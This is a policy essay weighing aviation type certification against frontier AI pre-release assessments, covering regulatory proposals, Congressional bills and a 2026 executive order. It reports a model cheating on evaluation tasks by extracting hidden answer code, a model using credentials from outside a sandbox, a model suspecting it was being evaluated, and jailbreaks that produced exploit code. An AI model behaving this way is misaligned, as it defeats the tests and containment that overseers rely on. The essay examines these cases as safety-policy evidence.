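# Aviation certification as a model for the length and rigour of AI safety assessment

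## How airliners are certified and how AI models are assessed

Type certification is how an aviation regulator decides whether an aircraft's design meets safety rules. If it does, the regulator issues a type certificate, which a new airliner needs before it can carry passengers. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says that certifying a new aircraft type takes between 5 and 9 years (*How Does the FAA Certify Aircraft?*, 2025). A changed version of a certified design, called a derivative, receives an amended type certificate, which typically takes 3 to 5 years. Boeing applied to certify one derivative, the 737 MAX, in January 2012, and the FAA completed the certification in March 2017.

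AI developers also assess their frontier models before release, often with outside help. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Publicly documented testing periods for these models last weeks.

People draw different conclusions from the gap between the years spent certifying an airliner and the weeks spent assessing an AI model. Some want a regulator to approve frontier models much as the FAA approves aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a detailed proposal of this kind, with type certification as its main template. Others prefer a review with a deadline of about a month, and others doubt that any approval before release should be relied on much. The two periods do not measure the same thing, so judging between these views requires some knowledge of what happens in each.

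### The steps of type certification

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases, from a first briefing to approval of the factory. The legal rules are in Part 21 of the US aviation regulations, which the government publishes online as the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. The FAA also has a much more detailed internal order for its staff, *Type Certification* (2007, with later amendments). *Type Certification* warns that few projects follow the steps in order, and it lets staff combine or skip some of them when a project is simple.

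A project usually begins before any application, when the manufacturer briefs the regulator on the design and points out what is new in it. The manufacturer can apply very early, because Part 21 requires only a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and whatever basic data exist. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years, unless the applicant shows when applying that the project needs longer. An applicant who overruns can file again or ask for an extension. With an extension, the design must meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued, so a slow project cannot enter service under very old rules.

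The FAA next sets the certification basis, the rules that this design must meet. It starts from the airworthiness rules in force on the date of application. If those rules do not adequately cover a novel or unusual feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. It can also grant exemptions, or accept a design that does not literally comply with a rule if other features compensate.

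For each rule, the applicant then proposes a means of compliance, which is the test, analysis or inspection it will use to show that the design meets the rule. It can also use simulation or argue that the design is similar to one the FAA has already approved. The certification plan contains these proposals, a list of the parts and prototypes to be tested, a schedule, and the names of any people who will make findings on the FAA's behalf. FAA specialists judge whether each method is technically sound and set the acceptance criteria. For a complex aircraft, they may accept an incomplete plan with the application, but the applicant must complete it before the official testing phase, so that both sides agree on what counts as a pass before a test is run.

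Analyses, inspections and ground tests follow. Before an official test, the applicant must show that the test article conforms to the drawings, materials and manufacturing processes in the design, and FAA inspectors check this themselves. The applicant may not then alter the article before the test without the FAA's permission. These rules are needed because a successful load test on a wing is evidence about a design only if the wing was built to that design.

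Flight testing has a similar order. The manufacturer's pilots fly first, and its test pilot signs a report of the results. The FAA reviews the report, authorises official testing and oversees the certification flights. Some flights check compliance with particular rules. Others check whether the aircraft and its equipment work reliably as a whole, and these must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type new to certificated aircraft, and at least 150 hours for most others. Flying must stop if the manufacturer's test pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight, or if a failure to comply with a rule would make further data meaningless or further flying unduly hazardous. It resumes when the manufacturer shows that it has corrected the problem.

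The regulations distinguish between showing compliance and finding it. The applicant shows compliance by submitting the design, test reports and computations, and by certifying in writing that it has met the rules. The FAA then decides whether to find compliance. It must also find that no feature of the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category, so it can refuse a design even if it satisfies every listed rule.

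The FAA delegates some of these findings to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's own authorised staff. Unless the FAA order specifies otherwise, an authorised designee can perform the duties that the order assigns to the agency's engineers, pilots and inspectors. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other professionals for nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers. The agency maintains that it has never let companies certify themselves. Since 2022, its policy has required organisations with delegated powers to investigate every allegation that managers interfered with the staff who exercise those powers, and to report the results.

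After a final board meeting, the FAA issues the type certificate, which covers the design and its operating limitations. The certificate normally has no expiry date, though the FAA can suspend or revoke it. To show that it can reproduce the design reliably, the manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which the FAA grants only after auditing the manufacturer's quality system. Each individual aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

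As part of continued airworthiness, the manufacturer must monitor, report and correct faults after an aircraft enters service. Under the eCFR text, a certificate holder must report certain failures, including engine failures and fires caused by a system fault, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred.

### The steps of a frontier model's assessment

AI developers have no equivalent of Part 21, and their practice varies by company and by model. The closest they have to a common record is the system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's recent card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with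 stricter safeguards in Fable. The card covers dangerous capabilities first, then cybersecurity and safeguards, and then alignment, meaning whether the model's goals and conduct are those its developer intended.

The work begins with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many run automatically. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic had the model try to rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. It found 89.6% of them. Other evaluations need people. In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model's help, and most participants thought the task impossible in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would have taken 15 working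 days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic compares such results with capability thresholds it defined itself. In an executive summary dated 1 September 2026, it judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

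A poor score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it depends heavily on the tester's access. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave METR not only the finished product but also a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer) and a guide to setting up the software through which the model acts. Anthropic switched off Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards for the vulnerability test, where a refusal could otherwise have been mistaken for inability.

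Safeguard tests check whether the filters around a model prevent people from misusing its dangerous abilities. Fable's filters block the generation of software exploits and most biology research tasks, and pass blocked requests to another Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean that the filters have become more precise or that they let more harmful requests through, and only determined attempts to get past them can show which is true.

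An alignment audit checks a model for hidden or unwanted goals and tendencies, and much of it is automated. Anthropic reported that an automated assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found a low level of misaligned behaviour, which includes deception and cooperation with misuse. The level was similar to that of an earlier model. For Mythos 5.2, the company also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that the model was supposed to stay inside. Besides running such tests, Anthropic monitors the model during training, reviews transcripts from internal use, and studies the model's inner workings.

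Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and the firm Frontier Design. A fully independent evaluator is outside the developer and free of its control, and current arrangements only partly meet that description. In two of METR's assessments, the testing was more independent than the reporting. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off the final version (METR, 2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

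The developer then publishes its system card and decides whether to release the model, so in aviation's terms it both shows compliance and finds it. The criteria also differ from aviation's. Mowshowitz complains that the November card left unclear what result in the biology exercise would have crossed Anthropic's next threshold, and he calls the judgements on marginal cases a matter of "vibes". He objects mostly to the method, since he agreed with the biology decision and thought that most such decisions turn out well. But he rejected the company's conclusion on the automation of AI research, citing METR's estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

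An FAA applicant would know the criterion for passing before the test. It is uncertain whether anyone could write such criteria for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* lists five main obstacles to its own proposal, including the difficulty of compiling a complete list of requirements and of designing reliable experiments to show that they are met.

### How long recent assessments took

The assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 has one of the clearer timelines of 2026, though it has gaps. METR had access to the model over 10 business days but does not give the start or end date. Drafting, Anthropic's review and METR's approval of the final text followed, also on unstated dates, and METR published the summary on 22 September 2026. Access must therefore have begun by about 9 September, and probably earlier, since the writing and review also took time.

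In those two weeks METR used five tasks and asked only whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. One task was a constrained version of a competition in AI research and development, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's own thresholds or assess the model's alignment.

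Other disclosures are less exact. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects several. Google gave outside groups access to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024 for "a number of weeks". Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The compilation also quotes the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluation methods. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for half that time, though it carried out only one part of the model's assessment.

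METR keeps longer exercises separate from its reports on individual models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises from 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. The broader questions in such exercises include whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

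These are mostly periods of outside access. A developer's own testing can start earlier and continue alongside the outsiders' work, and its start date is seldom public. The pace of releases gives some idea of how much time is available. Anthropic dated its summary for Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks later, on 9 November. That interval indicates how many separate assessments a developer may have to complete in a year, but it does not cap the length of each one, because the company could have begun testing the newer model before it released the older one.

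### What "length" can mean

Five years is about 130 times as long as ten business days in calendar time, but the two periods start at different stages of development. Aircraft certification can start when the design is a three-view drawing with some preliminary data, so the 5 to 9 years include much of the aircraft's design and construction. METR's period started when a working model was available to test. A closer equivalent to the aviation figure would run from the decision to train the model to its release, an interval developers do not usually publish.

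The number of years a certification takes is a poor measure of the expert labour involved, which can be surprisingly small. In *the road less traveled*, a 2003 article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), an official of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association estimated that a business jet of medium complexity required 16,000 hours of FAA staff time over five years. That is 3,200 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time employees. The same 16,000 hours would occupy 100 people for 20 eight-hour days, so a one-month AI review with a large enough staff could match the regulator's share of the labour in a five-year certification. The estimate is old, concerns a much smaller aircraft than an airliner, and leaves out the manufacturer's engineers, who do most of the work. The FAA also couldn't compress the job into a month, because its staff have to wait for designs,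 prototypes and test results.

Less has been published about the labour that goes into AI assessments. The scientific exercise with Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios and a limit of 16 hours, so participants spent at most about 500 hours on it in total, excluding preparation and grading. Apollo's refusal suggests that the time of people who can design good experiments is often scarce, and a longer assessment period helps only if those people are available.

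The length of an assessment also differs from the amount of testing in it. According to a marketing paper from Siemens, which sells engineering software, the original Boeing 787 underwent 4,645 hours of flight testing, in a certification that took eight years from application. A single aircraft flying without a break would log those hours in a little over six months. Manufacturers can shorten the calendar somewhat by flying several prototypes at once, but each prototype is expensive and flight hours can't be sped up. An AI developer with enough computers can run many copies of a model in parallel, so 1,800 sandbox scenarios need not take much longer than one. A short AI assessment may therefore include a very large number of tests. The exceptions are tests that depend on human participants or on watching a model through weeks of real use.

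Rigour is separate from all of these. It is how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and a useful check is to ask whether the result would have been different if the product were unsafe. A short programme can be much more rigorous than a long one whose tests miss the conditions in which the product fails.

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that more testing may do little to settle what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated during the tests, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes,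 though METR considers the test unreliable at the higher figure. Another month of the same tasks would not have closed that gap. A scoring rule agreed beforehand, like the acceptance criteria in an aircraft's certification plan, would have produced a single number, but it would not have shown what the model could do without cheating on the tasks where it cheated.

The choice of test matters at least as much as the scoring. Anthropic's automated assessment had rated misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low. In the later sandbox scenarios, the same model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, against 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The two results are compatible, because most of the scenarios had no solution except escape, so the 39% does not estimate how often the model would break out in ordinary work. But someone who had seen only the general assessment would have had little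 reason to expect the sandbox result. The improvement in Mythos 5.2 also needs caution, because Help Net Security notes that the newer model voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic thinks this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. An aircraft inspector who has compared a test article with its drawings can be fairly confident that the aircraft in service will behave as the prototype did, but an AI evaluator may lack that confidence even when testing the exact model that the public will use.

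## The case for aviation-style approval of AI models

An airliner is useful and widely sold, but it can kill hundreds of people if its makers get the design wrong. Supporters of aviation-style approval think the most capable AI models now belong in the same class. They mostly fear harms less direct than a crash. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into critical infrastructure, or it could act against its operators' wishes while it has access to important systems.

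Buyers cannot easily judge these dangers. An AI customer can try a model, but cannot see how the developer trained it, which tests it failed or how it behaves without its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows even whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Many potential victims are not buyers. An airline passenger can refuse to fly, but someone killed by a pathogen engineered with AI may never have used AI themselves. *Certified Safe* treats this as a market failure, because developers collect most of the rewards while the risks fall on everyone.

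Competition adds to the problem. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 newspaper report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date. A company that takes longer over testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and it can't easily prove to them that its model is safer. A rule that binds every large developer removes much of that risk.

A regulator's power to refuse a product can also change how companies design it. A developer that expects to be asked for evidence has a reason to plan for this while the design is still easy to change. *Certified Safe* suggests that this incentive could be stronger in AI than in aviation. An aircraft maker may go many years between new designs, but an AI developer whose best model falls behind within a year needs regular approvals, and therefore needs to keep the regulator's trust. The argument comes from studies of drug companies,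 which also depend on new products.

Approval can also benefit the industry. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety rules. People cite aviation mainly because of its later safety record. *Certified Safe*, written in 2024, counted two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, on more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 more people. The record is still very good, but pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation all contribute to it, so it cannot show how much of that safety comes from type certification.

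### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

The most prominent recent statement of this view is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June 2026. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws because, Amodei explains, the form of the dangers was still unclear and early rules might have missed them. He had seen this happen with the company's own voluntary policy, and he warns that requirements of little value could easily take up 95% of compliance effort. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed what a frontier model could do to computer security.

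Amodei wants the new rules to follow the example of agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He welcomed the Trump administration's executive order on AI but wanted to make testing mandatory.

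Amodei takes from aviation the principle that an authority can refuse to approve a dangerous product, but he does not say how long the tests should take. Elsewhere in the essay, he asks drug regulators to prepare for faster approvals, so he does not seem to value long reviews for their own sake.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published alongside the essay, proposes duties for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The duties would apply only to companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would receive the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models, be able to question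 the company, and publish a review.

The framework is more cautious than the essay. Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests a gate that each model must pass, but the framework does not make an evaluator's approval a condition of each release. It also presents the power to block models as a set of options for lawmakers. Under one option, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- the company had not completed and published the required documents or evaluations;
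- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access for a high-integrity evaluation;
- the company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use. Lawmakers could limit these powers by making the agency go to court for each remedy, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk.

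The violation concerning time is the closest Anthropic comes to requiring a specific duration. It has an advantage over a fixed number of days, because a small update may need much less scrutiny than a model with new abilities. But an agency would have to decide how much time is enough, and the framework has no benchmark for this. For instance, it is unclear whether METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 would have been enough.

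The FAA keeps a new airliner on the ground while it has unresolved doubts about the design, but under Anthropic's options, a company can release a model unless the agency establishes a violation. If the agency could not rely on its own judgement of risk, it would also lack the FAA's power to refuse a product that meets every listed requirement but still has an unsafe feature. Anthropic defends these limits on the grounds that there is not yet a mature field of independent evaluators and that a regulator could misuse broad discretion.

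### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* follows the FAA's procedure much more closely. Its scheme would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have to approve each one twice.

The developer needs the first approval before it starts training. In its application, it describes the model's design, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training, with a tolerance range around each prediction. Approval at this stage is meant to guard against theft. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and a thief who copies them has the model even if the developer never releases it.

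During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against the developer's own predictions. If the results fall outside the agreed ranges, the developer must revise its forecasts. If the model is much stronger than expected, the regulator might demand better security or pause the training. Meanwhile, the developer and regulator write the model's certification basis and a plan for showing that the model complies with it. Since training takes months, doing this work at the same time could save a good deal of time.

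The developer then runs the agreed experiments and submits results as they become available. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the regulator is satisfied, it issues the second approval, which lists the only conditions under which the developer may legally deploy the model.

*Certified Safe* sets no standard length for this process and leaves the timetable to the regulator and the developer. It assumes that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years, but Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1 and its launch of Fable 5.2 were only ten weeks apart. A regulator could keep up with that pace only if it treated many new models as modest changes to approved ones, much as the FAA does with derivative aircraft, and it would need a way to tell which changes were modest.

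The certification basis is the weakest part of the plan. Aviation rules can be very exact. For example, from 400 feet up in the take-off path, a twin-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2%, and emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes. *Certified Safe* offers no comparable list for AI. It warns that regulators might overlook kinds of harm that nobody has experienced yet, and that several dangers could combine in ways that separate tests miss. It suggests starting with broader principles and making them more specific with experience. Early approvals would therefore depend heavily on the regulator's judgement, and developers would know less than aircraft makers do about what they had to prove.

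### What a longer assessment could establish

Brundage and colleagues propose audits by private organisations under government supervision, though passing an audit would not be a condition of release. Their proposal is unusually clear about what extra time could achieve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
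|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that need skilled elicitation | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | About $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
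| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. On this scale, a one-month review of a single model can provide only limited assurance.

Auditors spend much of the additional time checking the developer. At AAL-1, they mostly take its statements at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat some of its internal tests to see whether it reported them fairly, interview its staff about how they make decisions, and confirm that the examined model is the one in use. At AAL-3, they watch major training runs and release decisions as they happen. These checks may not change the verdict on a model from an honest and careful developer, but outsiders have few other ways to know that a developer is honest and careful.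 The durations and costs are rough estimates, and only AAL-1 had been piloted when the proposal appeared.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do this checking itself, at least at first. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes binding federal standards and a team of examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Officials could order an immediate halt to dangerous development or deployment, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. Bank supervision is continuous, with no final approval like an aircraft's certificate, so the length of an assessment matters much less than how closely examiners watch.

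### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so it comes closest to aviation's system.

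The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is an emergency power, and developers would not need permission for ordinary releases. Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so reviewers would have no federal pass mark to apply.

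The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI bill in December. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

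### The view that certification would not be enough

Some people admire aviation's standards but doubt that any developer could meet them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, part of the book's online supplement, compares AI companies with air traffic control and crash investigation. One of its examples is an accident report that traces an engine failure to a fatigue crack in one fan blade. Investigators knew that the blade had completed 32,636 flight cycles, checked its alloy, and compared it with cracked blades from other engines.

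The supplement also cites NASA's limit of a 1-in-270 chance that a rocket launch kills its crew. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%, at least 27 times NASA's limit. The figures are not directly comparable, since NASA's applies to one launch and Amodei's is a personal estimate for AI as a whole. Still, he is far from claiming the level of safety that NASA requires for crews who volunteer.

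The supplement concludes that nobody can now build such a system safely, however careful they are, because developers do not understand what happens inside their models and humanity would get only one attempt. A regulator that accepted this and put the burden of proof on the developer would have to refuse every application, however long the review. Aviation, by contrast, could survive its accidents and learn from them. Investigators understood the crack in the fan blade so well partly because a similar blade had already failed in 2016. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have reached a similar practical conclusion to the supplement's. WLRN reports that in September they announced plans for a bill to permanently ban the development of "superintelligence".

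Amodei accepts part of this argument as a future possibility. He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps soon, look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, and that governments may then need stricter measures than he proposes. For now he prefers to regulate the dangers that are already emerging. He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether there is a period when certification is the right tool, and when that period is. The aviation model is useful only if such a period exists and regulators can recognise when it ends.

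### Whether approval would protect the largest companies

When Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. In September, President Trump made almost the opposite complaint about AI leaders' calls for regulation, writing that strong rules would drive their companies into bankruptcy.

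Outsiders cannot easily establish Anthropic's motives, but those motives do not change how a rule affects competition. A large developer also has a less self-interested reason to want common rules. If testing is voluntary, companies that test carefully bear costs that their rivals avoid.

Supporters address concerns about competition mainly by proposing to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and spending would exclude most start-ups, and ARI would cover only a handful of developers. *Certified Safe* concedes that established companies tend to win approval faster and with less evidence, but says subsidies for new entrants, which industry fees could fund, would easily fix this. The direct cost of an audit also looks manageable, since a company at Anthropic's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.2% of its annual revenue on a $1 million audit.

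Exemptions for small companies become harder to defend as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that matching a model that cost more than $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1 million by 2028. If the rules cover only rich companies, they may eventually miss dangerous models from small ones. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time, but that would bring small companies back under the rules and revive the original objection to including them.

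Delay may be a greater burden than fees. A company with approved models can keep selling them while it waits for a decision on its next one. A challenger seeking approval for its first frontier model has nothing comparable to sell, so each extra month of review costs it revenue and gives its rivals time to get further ahead.

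## The case for a short review with a deadline

Some people who want outsiders to examine frontier models before release think the examination should take about a month. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would work this way. The US government had chosen the same period for a voluntary scheme six weeks earlier. Several people have argued for a short review, including some who dislike both schemes.

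### Why a month might be enough

A review can be short if it covers only a few dangers. The FAA checks an airliner against every rule in its certification basis, but Hassabis wants reviewers to test models only for cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and deception or other dangers from models that act on their own. Testers have sometimes found serious faults in these areas quickly. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that the UK AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. METR had access to unreleased models at four developers for a month in the spring of 2026. These cases show that a short review can be useful, but we can't tell from them how much it misses.

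Developers also want to know how long a review will take. A company can plan its launch, sales contracts and computing capacity around a 30-day review, but not around one that might take three days or three months. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, compares AI with cryptocurrency in the early 2020s. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he recalls that even committed libertarians in that industry came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement.

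Frontier models also go out of date quickly. Ball writes that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and published its summary for Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. A 90-day review starting on launch day would have ended after the successor was ready. An airliner can stay on sale for decades, so its maker has much longer to recover the cost of a slow certification.

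This argument is weaker if every competitor has to wait equally long. Each model would reach the market a month late, but so would its replacement, so its period of high profits would be about as long as before. The loss is greater when some competitors escape the review. Andrew Curran, a commentator quoted in Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, warned in June that Chinese developers, by his estimate nine months behind, would start closing the gap if every American release were slow. A 30-day wait is a ninth of that lead, or a third if the lead is only three months.

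Delay also keeps useful models from the public. Ball argues that people defending computer systems need broad access to the best models, and that developers can learn how to set safeguards only from large-scale use. He thinks Anthropic was probably right to release Fable 5 with tight restrictions, but needed data from real users to loosen them safely. This is a reason to release models early under restrictions, but it applies much less when a model could cause irreversible harm on first use.

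### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order behind the American scheme, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had alarmed officials by limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order's review covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. The order states that its section on this review does not authorise compulsory licensing.

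The order places the 30 days before release to the partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The partners then have early access for a period that the order doesn't limit, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. The order also doesn't require officials to reach a conclusion by the end of their access, or say what should happen if they find a problem.

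An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days and that the rest of the signed order was substantially the same as earlier drafts.

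Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave senators a different account the day after the signing. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that he said the only change was to cut the deadline for setting up a cybersecurity clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. BGR's account is more convincing because it identifies the passage that changed, and Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* also reports that the cut applied to the review. Senator Mark Warner objected to the order being voluntary, which he believed would put the banking system and national security at risk.

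### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than the order to make Anthropic block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. AI Central's *Reauthorized* reports that the ban covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide.

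The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had simply asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic then showed that the same technique gave similar results on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It was unavailable for about a fifth of the time between its launch and Anthropic's summary for Fable 5.1.

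Anthropic's demonstration made a restriction on its models alone hard to justify, but it did not show that the weakness was harmless, because rival models with the same flaw might all have been dangerous. A standard written beforehand could have settled whether the government should judge a model by all the help it gives an attacker or only by help that other models don't already provide.

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, with officials approving access customer by customer (SAN, *The US has classified code as weapons before*, 2026). A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complied but called this "not our preferred long term model". By mid-July, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol after making significant changes at the government's request. According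 to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, both companies thought the government's moves were excessive for the safety issues officials had identified.

### How the framework has worked since August

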